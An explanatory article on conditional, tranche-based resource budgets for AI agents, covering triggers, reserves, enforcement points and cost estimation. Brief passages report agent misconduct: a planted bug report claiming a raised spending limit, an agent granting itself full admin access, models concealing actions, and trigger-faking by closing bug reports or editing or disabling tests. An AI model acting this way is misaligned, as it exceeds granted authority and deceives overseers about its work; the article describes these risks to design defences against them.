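# Pre-committed conditional resource budgets for AI systems

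## What a pre-committed conditional budget is

A pre-committed conditional budget is a limit, set before an AI system starts work, on the computing power, money or permissions it may use. The system receives each part of the budget only when a condition written in advance is met. The term is not established. Nearly the same design is also called an agent contract, a spending mandate or a consumable authorization, and some proposals apply it to AI hardware, where a chip would stop working without a fresh compute licence.

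Most pre-committed conditional budgets govern AI agents. An agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal over many steps, choosing each step based on the result of the last one. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and providers usually charge by the token. To affect anything beyond the text, the agent makes a tool call. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as a search, a command or a payment, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that nobody can list these calls in advance, because the user typically supplies only a goal and the agent chooses the operations as it learns more. The total cost is about as hard to predict as the calls.

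*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) retells a case from late 2025. An engineering team had deployed a research system of four agents, and two of them fell into a loop of asking each other for clarification. The loop ran for eleven days, and the team learned of it from an invoice for $47,000. The system had no stop condition, spending limit or live cost monitoring. At an even rate of spending, a $1,000 limit would have ended the loop in under six hours.

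### The parts, and an invented example

Suppose a company gives a software-maintenance agent, which fixes bugs and updates old code, $1,000 for one month. The agent can spend $400 from the start. Another $450 becomes available when the software's tests pass and a human reviewer signs off. The last $150 stays in reserve. The agent may hand part of the task and part of the budget to other agents, called sub-agents. However much money is left, the agent cannot write to production, the live system that customers use, until it meets a separate condition.

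The company here is the issuer, the party that grants the budget and sets its terms. The amounts limit how much of each resource the agent may use. Dollars are convenient because they combine model usage, rented machines and paid services in one figure, but a budget can also count tokens, hours or tool calls, and it can set several limits at once. A tranche is a part of the budget that the issuer releases all at once, and a trigger is the written condition for releasing a tranche or a permission. The reserve is a part that the issuer holds back for stated purposes, such as cleaning up half-finished work, and it has a trigger too.

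The enforcement point is the component that can block an action or expenditure, and it has to sit outside the model. Telling the agent in its instructions to stay under 400 dollars does not count as enforcement. Ye and Tan cite earlier work in which language models often exceeded tight token limits set in the prompt.

The expiry date and the rule for changes are easy to forget. The budget ends on the expiry date whether or not the agent has spent it, so that $300 left over from March does not become unexplained spending in June. The rule for changes sets who may change the terms during the work, and by what steps. If a budget has no such rule, whoever has the billing password changes it.

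Production access needs its own trigger because the money an agent spends is a poor measure of the harm it can do. An agent with five dollars left can still send an external email or delete a customer database, and the deletion may cost a fraction of a cent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that tasks with irreversible effects, such as these, call for stricter controls than tasks somebody can undo.

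### Alerts, caps, rate limits and approvals

Anyone who runs an agent on a commercial service already has simpler controls, so it is fair to ask what a conditional budget adds.

A spending alert sends a message when costs cross a threshold. Google Cloud's *Create, edit, or delete budgets and budget alerts* describes a basic product that tracks actual costs against planned ones and emails the people responsible. A customer can connect automatic responses to it, but the alert alone doesn't stop spending, and Google's actual cost figures sometimes take more than 24 hours to appear. An agent that starts looping on a Friday evening could use up the month's 1,000 dollars before anyone opens the email.

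A plain cap does stop spending, but not exactly at the set amount. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a cap that pauses new requests to one service in one project once their estimated cost passes that amount. Requests already running finish, and the customer pays for them and for any others that got through before the cost data updated. Google Cloud advises customers to set the cap slightly below their real limit to allow for this overshoot. Someone with the right permission can lift the cap manually, but it will not trigger again that month unless they also raise the amount. At the start of the next month, the count returns to zero and the service resumes. Mistral's *Usage limits* describes a similar cap, under which requests fail until the next billing period or until the customer raises the limit.

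A better cap could fix most of those weaknesses, but the whole sum would still be available from the start. An agent that has broken half the tests by the third day can keep spending, and next month it gets the full amount again. In the example, the agent gets the second tranche only if the tests pass and the reviewer approves, so a bad start costs the company 400 dollars, plus any reserve the company chooses to release.

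Rate limits restrict how quickly a system can use a resource. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes the token bucket, a store of permits (unrelated to tokens of text) that refills continuously up to a maximum while each request draws it down. This stops sudden bursts and gives people time to notice a fault. It does not limit total spending, for which Anthropic has a separate monthly cap. To hold the maintenance agent to 1,000 dollars by rate alone, the company would have to limit it to about 1.39 dollars an hour, day and night for thirty days, which is too little for an agent that needs to do 60 dollars' worth of work on a Tuesday afternoon.

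When people have to approve every action an AI system takes, they stop reading the requests, which weakens what looks like the strictest form of control. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers swapped one prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

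Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing the prompts with that check, and the testers were in a test environment, where mistakes had little consequence for them. Low stakes don't explain the whole result, because testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after fifty or more prompts, when the stakes were no lower. Approving actions one at a time also fails to control total spending. Three hundred approvals of a four-dollar job can each be sensible and still add up to 1,200 dollars.

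The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude put to them. This fits the idea that people look harder at a few large decisions than at hundreds of small ones, which a conditional budget relies on, though plans may also contain more to object to than single commands do. Zhou and Zhang distinguish a grant, which hands over part of the user's authority under stated conditions, from an approval, which confirms one sensitive operation or widens the grant. The 1,000-dollar budget is a grant with one or two approvals at points the company chose beforehand. It can also include a cap and alerts, but it cannot prevent a cheap, harmful action that the agent's permissions already allow.

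### Why the terms come first

Once work is under way, there is nearly always a case for spending more. When the agent nears the end of its 400 dollars, it will probably have a repair half done and a plausible argument that another 50 would finish it. The argument may be right, but the person judging it has already paid for the first half and depends on the agent's account of how much work remains.

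None of this requires bad intent. Tomašev and colleagues think most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they note experiments in which models concealed what they were doing. Agents also overreach in ordinary work. In one internal case Anthropic describes, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. The automated check could catch the mismatch because the request had already fixed the proper scope.

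An attacker can try to raise an agent's limit just by leaving text where the agent will read it. For example, a bug report might say that the finance department has doubled the limit. Zhou and Zhang argue that information can influence an agent's decisions without giving the agent authority, so the agent may use the report to find the bug but cannot treat anything in it as approval. A company can maintain this distinction much more easily if the limit is a stored figure that the agent cannot edit.

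The issuer's own staff may also want to loosen the budget when a deadline is close. People tend to remove controls that get in their way, and Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed altogether. Terms written in advance give staff something to hold to under pressure, but they commit the issuer to very little if it can change them immediately and without anyone else's agreement.

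The drawback of setting terms early is that nobody can foresee every case. Suppose that in the second week a serious security hole turns up in a library the agent maintains, and the urgent fix breaks several of the tests that the trigger depends on. The agent has already spent its 400 dollars, and the failing tests keep the next 450 locked when the company most wants to spend it.

Zhou and Zhang see it as a basic difficulty of agent work that the plan is often incomplete when somebody grants the authority, because the agent discovers what it needs only by looking. Tomašev and colleagues go further and argue that oversight should adapt to conditions. They think fixed checks suit stable conditions, while highly uncertain work needs people to step in as problems come up. That seems right for open-ended research, which a rigid schedule of tranches would fit badly. Routine maintenance is more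 predictable, so a reserve and a workable rule for changes can absorb many of the surprises. Tying triggers to results and leaving the method open also helps. Ye and Tan take that separation from the economics of incomplete contracts, in which the parties know they cannot write down every contingency.

### Older ideas behind the design

Much of the design comes from computer security. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight principles for protecting stored information. The best known is least privilege, which gives every program and user only the permissions the job requires, to limit the damage from an accident or error. Others closely match parts of a conditional budget. One is that the system refuses access unless a rule permits it, just as a tranche stays locked until its trigger is met. Another is that the system checks every access,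 which is the enforcement point's job in a conditional budget. A third is that a lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because no single accident or deception can open it. This is why a conditional budget uses both tests and a reviewer.

Agents make least privilege harder to apply, since an agent can choose among several plans that need different permissions, and the smallest sufficient set depends on which plan it picks. The principle also mainly limits kinds of access. A program with permission to call a paid service may call it once or a million times, so a budget has to add a limit on quantity. Saltzer and Schroeder recognized that when permissions change during use, letting a user finish may be unacceptable, but cutting the user off at once may badly disrupt the work. Google's cap takes the first option, letting running requests finish and billing for them.

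Escrow contributes the idea of setting resources aside where neither side can simply take them. A house buyer pays a deposit to a third party, who passes it to the seller when the sale completes. The seller can see that the money exists, and the buyer knows that the seller cannot have it early. A company that budgets for its own agent usually holds the 450 dollars itself. This is weaker than escrow because the company could spend the money elsewhere or refuse to release it after the trigger is met. An independent holder matters more when the issuer and the agent's operator are different parties with reason to distrust each other.

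The third source is the study of computation under time limits. *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002) uses "anytime algorithm" for any method whose answer improves with the time available, and divides these methods into two kinds. A contract algorithm must be given its running time before it starts, sets its internal parameters to fit, and may produce no useful result if stopped early. An interruptible algorithm can return its best answer so far at any moment. Many writers, including Ye and Tan, use "anytime" only for the interruptible kind. Contract algorithms are often easier to design, but they may make poor use of spare time if they finish early or the deadline moves.

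Ye and Tan argue that a budget known in advance turns an agent into a contract algorithm. This is a little overstated, since their own evidence shows that models overrun tight limits. A contract algorithm plans its work to have an answer ready in time, while an agent may reach the limit with the job half done. The comparison is still useful for thinking about tranches, because an agent that receives its budget in tranches can be sure only of the first one.

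Running a contract algorithm repeatedly with longer allowances, say 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, and keeping the last finished result makes it interruptible. The worst moment to stop is just before a run ends. Someone who stops this series just short of 15 hours has only the 4-hour result, which would have taken 4 hours in total if the deadline had been known from the start. As the doubling continues, the worst-case ratio of total time to the length of the last finished run approaches four, and Bernstein and colleagues cite a proof that no schedule on a single processor can guarantee a lower ratio.

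The factor of four assumes that each run starts from nothing. The maintenance agent keeps its code between tranches, so it should lose much less. But if it plans 850 dollars of work as a single job and the reviewer refuses to sign, the company may have paid 400 dollars for a half-converted program that nobody can use. It is safer to define the first tranche as work that is useful by itself, such as a set of finished bug fixes that leave the software working, and to have the agent plan for 400 dollars until the next 450 arrives.

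## Setting the amounts and the reserve

The maintenance agent's budget of 400, 450 and 150 dollars has so far been an assumption. A company choosing real figures has to decide which resources to count, estimate what the work will cost, and judge how far off that estimate could be.

### What to count

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, calculate the cost of a web-search agent as the price of its tokens plus the price of its calls to each tool. But they set their limits in tool calls, because calls determine how much outside information the agent can gather. They also consider it often impractical to set an accurate token budget in advance for work with many steps.

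Tokens are also hard to count because an agent's software usually sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, so the model reads the early parts many times. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied eight models on 500 real software problems and found that this repeated input drove the cost, even with discounts for text the provider had stored. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a token allowance that counts each piece of text once, however often the software resends it. That count is a reasonable measure of work done, but multiplying it by a price per token won't give the amount a company is billed.

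A single total also hides which resource is running out, since an agent can have plenty of one and almost none of another. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the tokens a model generates from the money, time and stock that its actions commit. In its simulated warehouse, buying more stock raises revenue but fills the building, and borrowing provides cash now but creates repayments later.

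For the maintenance agent, the company might set limits of 400 dollars, 2,000 tool calls, eight hours on any one task, ten emails outside the company and no writes to production. The time limit catches an agent that has stalled while holding a rented machine. The limits on emails and production writes cover harm that the dollar limit would miss.

### The Agent Contracts framework

Ye and Tan put limits like these into a contract with seven parts, written C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ).

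| Part | What it fixes | For the maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|
| I | The inputs the agent accepts | Bug reports from the company's own tracker |
| O | The form and minimum quality of the output | A code change with a written explanation |
| S | The tools and skills the agent may use | Code editor, test runner, sub-agents |
| R | The amount of each resource | 400 dollars, 2,000 tool calls |
| T | The start and the duration | Thirty days from the first of the month |
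| Φ | The success criteria | Tests pass and the reviewer signs |
| Ψ | The events that end the contract regardless | A limit reached, expiry, cancellation, an unrecoverable error |

The limits in R apply separately, and exceeding any one of them ends the contract, so an agent cannot exchange unused tokens for extra searches. Ye and Tan measure how close the agent is to stopping by the highest fraction used of any limit, including time. If the agent has used 55% of its money, 40% of its time and 90% of its calls, the figure is 90%. A simple rule could warn somebody when the figure reaches 80%.

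A contract starts as a draft. The system reserves the resources and begins monitoring when the contract is activated. The contract then ends in exactly one of four states: fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated from outside. The definitions of these states overlap slightly. Ye and Tan allow consumption up to and including the limit, but they also list consumption equal to the limit as a violation, so an agent that spends exactly its 400-dollar limit has both complied with and violated its contract. A contract that runs past its time could also count as either violated or expired. Whoever writes the software has to settle these cases, particularly if the next tranche depends on how the last contract ended.

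When several agents share a budget, Ye and Tan set aside a reserve and offer three ways to divide the rest. Suppose the maintenance agent has three sub-agents and reserves 40 of its 400 dollars. Equal division gives each sub-agent 120 dollars. Division in proportion to the expected difficulty of their tasks, say 3 to 2 to 1, gives them 180, 120 and 60 dollars. Under negotiation, each sub-agent requests an amount and a coordinator grants it up to a cap. The cap guards against inflated requests, although requests that are too small may be more common. When Bai and colleagues asked models to predict their own token use before starting, the predictions were systematically too low, and their correlation with actual use was 0.39 at best.

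The shares and the reserve together may not exceed the issuer's whole budget. The same rule applies at each level below, so a sub-agent with 120 dollars cannot hand out 130.

Unused money joins the reserve in a common pool. If the first sub-agent finishes its job for 150 of its 180 dollars, the pool grows from 40 to 70 dollars, which the other two can draw on. Ye and Tan's formula for the pool adds returned money, but a working ledger must also subtract what the pool has already paid out. Pooling also lets one stuck sub-agent use up what the efficient ones saved, so it makes sense to limit how much each can draw.

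Ye and Tan put the usual reserve at 10 to 15% of the budget, to cover coordination and unexpected costs. They offer no data for this range, so it is at most a starting point. The company's reserve of 150 dollars out of 1,000 is at the top of the range.

### What the four experiments tested

Ye and Tan tried the framework with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, two of Google's cheaper models. In the coding experiment, one agent wrote Python code and another tested it, then approved it or sent it back. The agents attempted each of 70 problems twice, once with a contract and once without. The contract limited them to 50,000 tokens, six model calls and three rounds, and their prompts showed how much they had used. Without it, they had up to six rounds, no token limit and no budget information. Average use was 90% lower with the contract, at 3,461 tokens instead of 34,606, and the variance in token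 use was 525 times lower.

Most of that saving must come from the tighter limit on rounds and the different prompts, because no run reached the 50,000-token cap. The average run under contract used about 7% of the cap, and the reported variance is too small for any run to have used more than about 30,000 tokens. Rounds fell by 43% and model calls by half, and tokens per call also fell, from roughly 3,800 to 770. The prompts may have made the agents briefer. Fewer rounds would also have shortened the average call, since later rounds carry longer histories. Only an experiment that changed the round limit and the prompts separately could distinguish their effects.

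The contract may also have lowered the success rate, which fell from 60.0% (42 of 70 problems) to 52.9% (37 problems). Ye and Tan report that this 7.1-point drop is not statistically significant (p = 0.13), so it could be chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a large loss. The 95% interval implied by the p-value runs from a loss of about 16 points to a gain of about 2. With a 16-point loss, a company would save tokens but fail to solve more than a quarter of the problems it could have solved without the contract.

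In the second experiment, three agents (a researcher, an analyst and a report writer) worked in sequence on 50 topics, with 100,000 tokens between them and at most six web searches for the researcher. Ye and Tan report that the agents' shares never added up to more than the total. Adding up the shares before the start can guarantee this, but it doesn't keep each agent within its share. In one run, an agent with 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. It went 40% over because the monitor can count a model call's tokens only after the call returns.

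The variance in report quality, as scored by language models, was also 26.7 times lower under contract, but most of that difference came from a single very low-scoring run in the other condition. Without that run, it was 1.4 times lower.

For the third experiment, Ye and Tan gave 50 logic puzzles to a model in three modes:

| Mode | Reasoning effort | Time limit | Timed out | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
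| Urgent | None | 30 seconds | 26% | 70% |
| Economical | Low | 60 seconds | 14% | 76% |
| Balanced | Medium | 90 seconds | 10% | 86% |

They read this as a trade-off between resources and quality, but the balanced mode solved 16 points more than the urgent mode and timed out 16 points less often. If every timeout counted as a failure, the two modes gave wrong answers equally often, and the balanced mode's longer time limit could explain the whole gap. The result is still useful for setting a deadline, but it is weak evidence that allowing more reasoning improved the answers.

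The last experiment used 24 crisis-communication tasks. Agents with a quality threshold and a limit on rounds used 23% fewer tokens, with no significant difference in quality. One agent without those limits got stuck evaluating its work and never submitted anything, while the version with limits finished.

These results support limiting rounds and stopping loops. They are little help in deciding how large a budget should be, because the coding agents never came close to using up theirs.

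### Sizing the first tranche

Past resource use is a better guide than a person's sense of how hard a job is. Bai and colleagues compared token use with experts' estimates of how long each software problem would take a developer, and found that the two were only modestly related. About 7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

The same job can also cost different amounts each time it is run. Bai and colleagues ran each problem four times per model, and the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, or 30 times as much in extreme cases. The expensive runs weren't reliably better. Accuracy tended to level off at intermediate cost, and in the most expensive runs the model often opened and edited the same files repeatedly. Token use also depends on the model. On the same problems, two of the eight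 models used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5.

The issuer controls part of the cost. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that cutting a full task specification down to a plain prose description raised token use by 29.7%. Better bug reports might therefore save the company more than a tighter limit would, but they wouldn't make costs more predictable, because the spread between identical runs stayed the same under every specification tested.

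Anthropic recommends running a representative sample of tasks with no stated budget, recording the tokens each one uses, and starting from the 99th percentile, the amount that 99 tasks in 100 stay within. That suits a limit on one task, but a tranche covers many tasks, and those that use few tokens partly offset those that use many. Multiplying the 99th percentile by the number of tasks would therefore set aside far too much.

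Suppose the tasks in the company's sample cost an average of 18 dollars each, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 12 dollars. The company wants the first tranche to pay for 20 tasks. Their expected cost is 360 dollars, so a 400-dollar tranche leaves a margin of 40 dollars.

If the costs are independent, meaning that one task's cost doesn't help predict another's, the standard deviation of the total is 12 × √20, or about 54 dollars. Under a normal (bell curve) approximation, there is about a 77% chance that 400 dollars is enough.

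But maintenance tasks are unlikely to be independent. They share a codebase, a model and a set of tests, and if the tests are slow or the code is badly documented, most of the tasks will run over. For n tasks with standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ between each pair, the variance of the total is nσ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ). With 20 tasks and a correlation of 0.3, the factor 1 + (n − 1)ρ equals 6.7. The standard deviation of the total rises to about 139 dollars, and the chance of staying within 400 dollars falls to about 61%.

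| Correlation between tasks | Standard deviation of the total | Chance that 400 dollars suffices | Chance with the 150-dollar reserve added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 dollars | 77% | Over 99% |
| 0.3 | 139 dollars | 61% | 91% |
| 0.63 | 193 dollars | 58% | 84% |

The 0.3 comes from large government projects. *Correlation between Cost Elements*, part of a cost guide from GAO, the US government's audit office, cites a Defense Department and NASA handbook that recommends 0.3 when no better data is available. It also mentions academic suggestions of 0.25, 0.45 and 0.63. None of these figures were derived from AI agents, so the company should replace them with its own once it has a few months of records. Assuming zero in the meantime would be worse, because the company could estimate the average cost correctly and still hold too small a reserve. In GAO's example of an airframe costing about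 $2.6 billion, adding strong correlation barely moved the median but raised the 80th percentile by $24 million.

Agent costs have a long right tail, so a single looping task could use up the tranche, even though the normal approximation makes this look almost impossible. A separate limit of perhaps 60 dollars per task would contain most of that risk.

At a correlation of 0.3, the company would need about $590 to be 95% sure of finishing all 20 tasks. It could also plan only 16 tasks, which would raise the chance that $400 is enough from 61% to about 84%.

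### Who should hold the reserve

The last column of the table is calculated as if all 150 dollars of the reserve were available for overruns in the first tranche. But any money the agent draws then is gone before the second tranche, and the reserve also has to pay for ending the work safely and checking it. Suppose the company sets aside 70 dollars for unexpected costs, 30 for a safe ending and 50 for checks. At a correlation of 0.3, the chance of covering the first 20 tasks falls from 91% to about 79%.

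Government contractors have long used the first kind of reserve. Under the US Department of Energy's *Establishment and Usage of Management Reserve* (2024), the contractor's project manager controls the reserve, sizes it by the project's risks, and does not earmark it for any particular risk. *Baseline Change Proposals and Contingency* (2013), by EFCOG, an association of the department's contractors, describes a second fund that the department holds. According to EFCOG, the project manager can draw on the contractor's reserve without the department's approval but must account for every draw.

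In the software company, the employee responsible for the agent's work controls the reserve, as the project manager does. If the agent could draw on the reserve itself, its budget would be 470 dollars. The employee can release the money without a meeting, but should record the amount and the reason so that the company can see whether the reserve runs out every month, which would mean the estimate was bad.

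The reserve pays for a safe shutdown, which includes undoing half-finished changes, saving results and leaving a note for whoever takes over. Neither the agent nor an employee should hold this money, because the agent might spend it on one more attempt at the repair and the employee might be asleep when the agent needs it. The enforcement point can hold it instead, releasing it automatically when the working budget runs out and only for a short list of clean-up operations. The company can decide how large the reserve should be by rehearsing a shutdown at an awkward moment and measuring the cost.

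If no tokens are reserved for the answer, a model can spend its whole budget on reasoning. In a small experiment, Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, gave an 8-billion-parameter model 256 tokens for each school mathematics problem, with step-by-step reasoning switched on. On average, the model spent all 256 tokens on reasoning and none on the answer. It scored 8.4%, and the tokens cost as much as if they had produced answers.

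Whoever carries out the checks should hold the money for them. If tests and review were paid for from the agent's own funds, overspending would leave less for checking when the agent's work most needed it. This part of the budget is easier to set because the company knows roughly how many checks it has planned and what each costs. It should include enough for a second round after a rejection.

### Telling the agent its budget

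An agent can plan around a limit only if it knows the limit, so most designs put the budget in the prompt. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that this helps agents use resources sensibly but doesn't reliably keep them within budget.

*To Call or Not to Call* (2026) tested how models use paid tools under a stated budget. It reports that most models made fewer calls as the price rose but still systematically exceeded the budget. Two often exceeded it even when a call cost more than 50 dollars. When the prompt only implied the cost, every model failed to control its tool use.

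Stated token limits have a similar record. According to *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026), an explicit instruction can influence how long a model reasons but cannot reliably enforce a limit. Its experiments therefore also inserted the marker that ends reasoning once the model had used a set number of tokens, which gave firmer control. For most models, accuracy rose sharply over the first few thousand reasoning tokens and then levelled off. *BudgetThinker* (2025) reports that a model with no budget training followed limits poorly, while one trained with regular signals about its remaining tokens used nearly the whole allowance without large overruns.

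However, firm limits can reduce accuracy. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports tests of six models under limits from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens and with practically no limit. Accuracy dropped substantially as the limits tightened, but less for models that naturally reasoned briefly. With practically no limit, the models' average use ranged from 4,844 to 18,099 tokens, so a limit that is generous for one model can be far too low for another.

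Showing an agent its remaining budget can still improve its work. Liu and colleagues added a running count of used and remaining tool calls to a search agent's prompt, while separate software stopped the agent when the calls ran out. With ten calls allowed per tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 12.8% of a set of hard research questions correctly, compared with 10.3% without the count. Without the count, an agent needed a limit of 100 calls to reach 12.6%, and it cost about 46% more than the agent with the count. But when both had the ten-call limit, the agent with the count cost more, at 6.8 cents per question compared with 5.2. The count encouraged it to use its allowance, which is fine when the issuer wants the allowance used and something else enforces the limit.

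Anthropic offers a version of this countdown for several of its models and calls it "a soft hint, not a hard cap". A model may exceed the budget if interrupting an action would do more harm than finishing it. Anthropic also warns that a model given far too little for a job may refuse it, drastically reduce its scope or stop early, so a company that states a deliberately low figure to discourage waste could get an agent that won't start. Anthropic tells customers who need a firm ceiling to add a hard limit on each request. *BOSS* (2026) describes a way to guarantee that the total stays within a limit, by checking the most each call could use before making it.

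Even an agent that has access to its remaining budget predicts poorly whether it will be enough. Lin and colleagues recorded runs by five models, replayed them step by step, and asked the same model at each step how much more budget it would need or whether the task had become impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and task environment, the models underestimated how much more they would need more often than they overestimated it. On runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

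The rare admissions of failure were more useful. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping at the first "impossible" would have saved 28 to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. They used recorded runs, so the estimate leaves out the tokens needed to ask at every step. Asking the maintenance agent after each task and sending any "impossible" to the responsible employee would use few tokens. The employee could then drop the job before the agent uses the rest of its allowance. The agent should not get any of the reserve for predicting success.

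## Writing the triggers

The company wants to release the second tranche if the agent has done good work. An enforcement point cannot check for good work, so somebody has to restate that as a condition that a program or a named person can judge true or false.

The condition for unlocking more money has to count something the agent achieved. For example, the company could require fixes for at least 16 of the 20 bugs in the first tranche, where a fix means that a test for the bug failed on the old code and passes on the new. All the older tests must still pass. Requiring only that all tests pass isn't enough, because they usually pass on the first of the month, before the agent has done anything. An agent that spent its 400 dollars and changed nothing would then unlock another 450.

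The company's build server should run these tests, because a report from the agent is only a claim. *Loop Engineering* (2026) proposes recording six fields for each piece of evidence: the claim, the item checked, its version, the verifier, the result and the time. Work counts as complete only if every required claim has a passing record for the current version. If the agent changes one line after the reviewer signs, the company needs a new signature. *LoopSkill* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies each version by a digest, a short code calculated from the files' contents, so a review of a different file with the same name does not count.

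A server may accept a request to install new code and then fail to run it, so the acceptance doesn't prove that the new code is running. *Loop Engineering* recommends reading the evidence, where practical, from a system other than the one that took the action. Here, the company would query the live system for the version it is running. A trigger also has to check what a record contains, because a file can be present but malformed, as *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) points out. A trigger that only looks for a file of test results would accept an empty one.

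Some conditions sound measurable but aren't. Ye and Tan give the example of a code-review agent that must correctly identify 80% of the issues. Calculating that percentage requires knowing every issue in the code, so the condition works in a trial where the company plants the faults itself, but not in live work.

### Kinds of trigger

Each kind of trigger can be wrong without anyone cheating, and most can also be faked.

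| Trigger | Example | How it can be wrong | How someone could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone | 16 of 20 bugs fixed | The agent fixes the 16 that matter least | The agent closes bug reports without fixing anything |
| Date | The 15th of the month | The date arrives however bad the work is | Changing the clock the software reads |
| Outside event | A supplier announces a security flaw | The notice is late or concerns another version | Sending a false notice |
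| Human signature | The reviewer approves the code | The reviewer hasn't read it, or read an earlier version | Using the reviewer's account |
| Test result | All tests pass | The tests miss the fault, or fail at random | Editing or disabling the tests |
| Absence of an alarm | No fault reports for seven days | Nobody was looking | Blocking the alarm |

Dates are hard to fake but contain no information about the work. They are more useful as limits, such as "not before the 10th", than as reasons to release money. People who sign off on work can judge things no test measures, such as whether a fix will be easy to maintain, but a signature can mean little when people give hundreds of them, as the approval figures for Claude Code show.

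The absence of an alarm is the weakest kind of trigger, because it can also mean that the monitor is broken. The company should at least require a regular signal that the monitor is working. *H-CRSPV* (2026) requires positive evidence as well as the absence of a valid challenge before a language model is released. A release with the right evidence becomes provisional, and nobody can use it yet. A valid challenge before the deadline revokes it, a malformed challenge has no effect, and a release whose evidence is still incomplete at the deadline expires. The company could treat the second tranche the same way, making it provisional on Monday, when the tests pass and the reviewer signs, and releasing it on Thursday if nobody has raised a valid objection.

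### Missing, old and borderline evidence

If the build server is down on the day the agent finishes, the enforcement point has no test result. The usual rule is refusal by default, which treats missing evidence like a failed check. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, gives each mandatory check three possible results (pass, fail and unknown), and only a pass allows the action. If the required reviewer is unavailable, the action waits or stops, and a passed deadline never counts as approval. A company that adopts this rule should name a backup reviewer in advance.

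Refusal by default can also block good work. Zhao and colleagues gave coding agents 30 minutes to solve each of a set of real software problems. An ordinary agent solved 14 of 20, and an agent with an independent reviewer solved 11 of 19. LoopSkill, which also refused any step whose records did not match exactly, solved 7 of 19. None of LoopSkill's 19 runs reached its final confirmation, so even the seven correct repairs would not have released a tranche that depended on that confirmation.

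The solution rates are weak evidence, because the researchers cut the study from 140 planned runs to 60 after seeing interim results, and the gap between LoopSkill and the reviewed agent could be chance (p = 0.125). Thirty minutes is also short for a system with so many steps. But zero confirmations in 19 runs is a plain failure. A company could find a similar fault in its own trigger by testing it on work it already knows is good.

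Zabolotnii notes that refusal can do harm by delaying care or denying service, so it isn't always the safer default. In the maintenance budget, the 30 dollars for a safe shutdown should become available even if the monitoring has failed, since that is when the agent most needs to stop cleanly.

Evidence should expire when what it describes could have changed. A test result for one exact version of the code stays informative for a while, because that version does not change. A security scan compares the code with a list of known flaws that grows daily, so last week's clean scan may be out of date even if the code is the same. The company might accept test results for a week and scans for a day.

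The trigger also needs an expiry date. Without one, the agent could unlock 450 dollars on the 29th and have only a day to spend it. If the trigger expires on the 24th, the company keeps the money and can decide again next month.

Some conditions have to keep holding after the release. Suppose the company lets the agent merge minor fixes without review as long as at least 18 of its last 20 fixes were correct. An agent with exactly 18 can lose the permission after one bad fix and regain it after the next good one. Hysteresis prevents this by setting a higher threshold for gaining a permission than for keeping it. For example, the company could grant the permission at 19 correct fixes and withdraw it only below 17, so an agent with 17 or 18 keeps its current status.

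*Can LLM Agents Learn to Test?* (2026) specifies a similar gap between thresholds for the stored experience of agents that test mobile apps. A new entry becomes confirmed after successful reuse in at least two separate sessions if its confidence score is at least 0.60. It becomes stale after repeated failures if its score is below 0.40, and it stays tentative between those scores. A new version of the app makes a confirmed entry suspect until the agent rechecks it. These are design requirements, and the published software does not show that they are enforced.

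*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) suggests that agents should often lose authority faster than they gain it, and that hysteresis should never delay the response to a confirmed critical failure. The record of past changes must be stored where the agent cannot edit it. These measures cannot recover money the agent has already spent, so hysteresis matters mainly for permissions and the unspent part of a tranche.

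### Weighted scores and vetoes

With several checks, the company needs a rule for combining them. Ye and Tan give each success condition a weight and count the contract as fulfilled when the weights of the passed conditions add up to a threshold:

Σ wᵢ · passᵢ ≥ θ

Here passᵢ is 1 if condition i holds and 0 otherwise, and θ is the threshold. Suppose the company adds a security scan to the second tranche's trigger, weights the tests at 0.4, the review at 0.4 and the scan at 0.2, and sets the threshold at 0.8. If the tests and the review pass, the score is 0.8, and the enforcement point releases the 450 dollars even though the scan has found a vulnerability.

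The scan has no effect on which releases are approved, although its weight of 0.2 makes it look like a fifth of the decision. If the tests or the review fail, a clean scan brings the score only to 0.6, and if both pass, the scan isn't needed.

Raising the threshold to 0.9 fixes this by requiring all three checks. In general, when the weights add up to 1, a weighted score is equivalent to an all-must-pass rule only if the threshold exceeds 1 minus the smallest weight. Otherwise the condition with the smallest weight can fail alone without stopping the release. Zabolotnii proves the corresponding result for risk scores, which block an action when the total weight of the triggered warnings reaches a threshold. When each warning is either on or off and occurs alone in at least one case, the score matches the all-must-pass rule on every case if and only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest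 weight.

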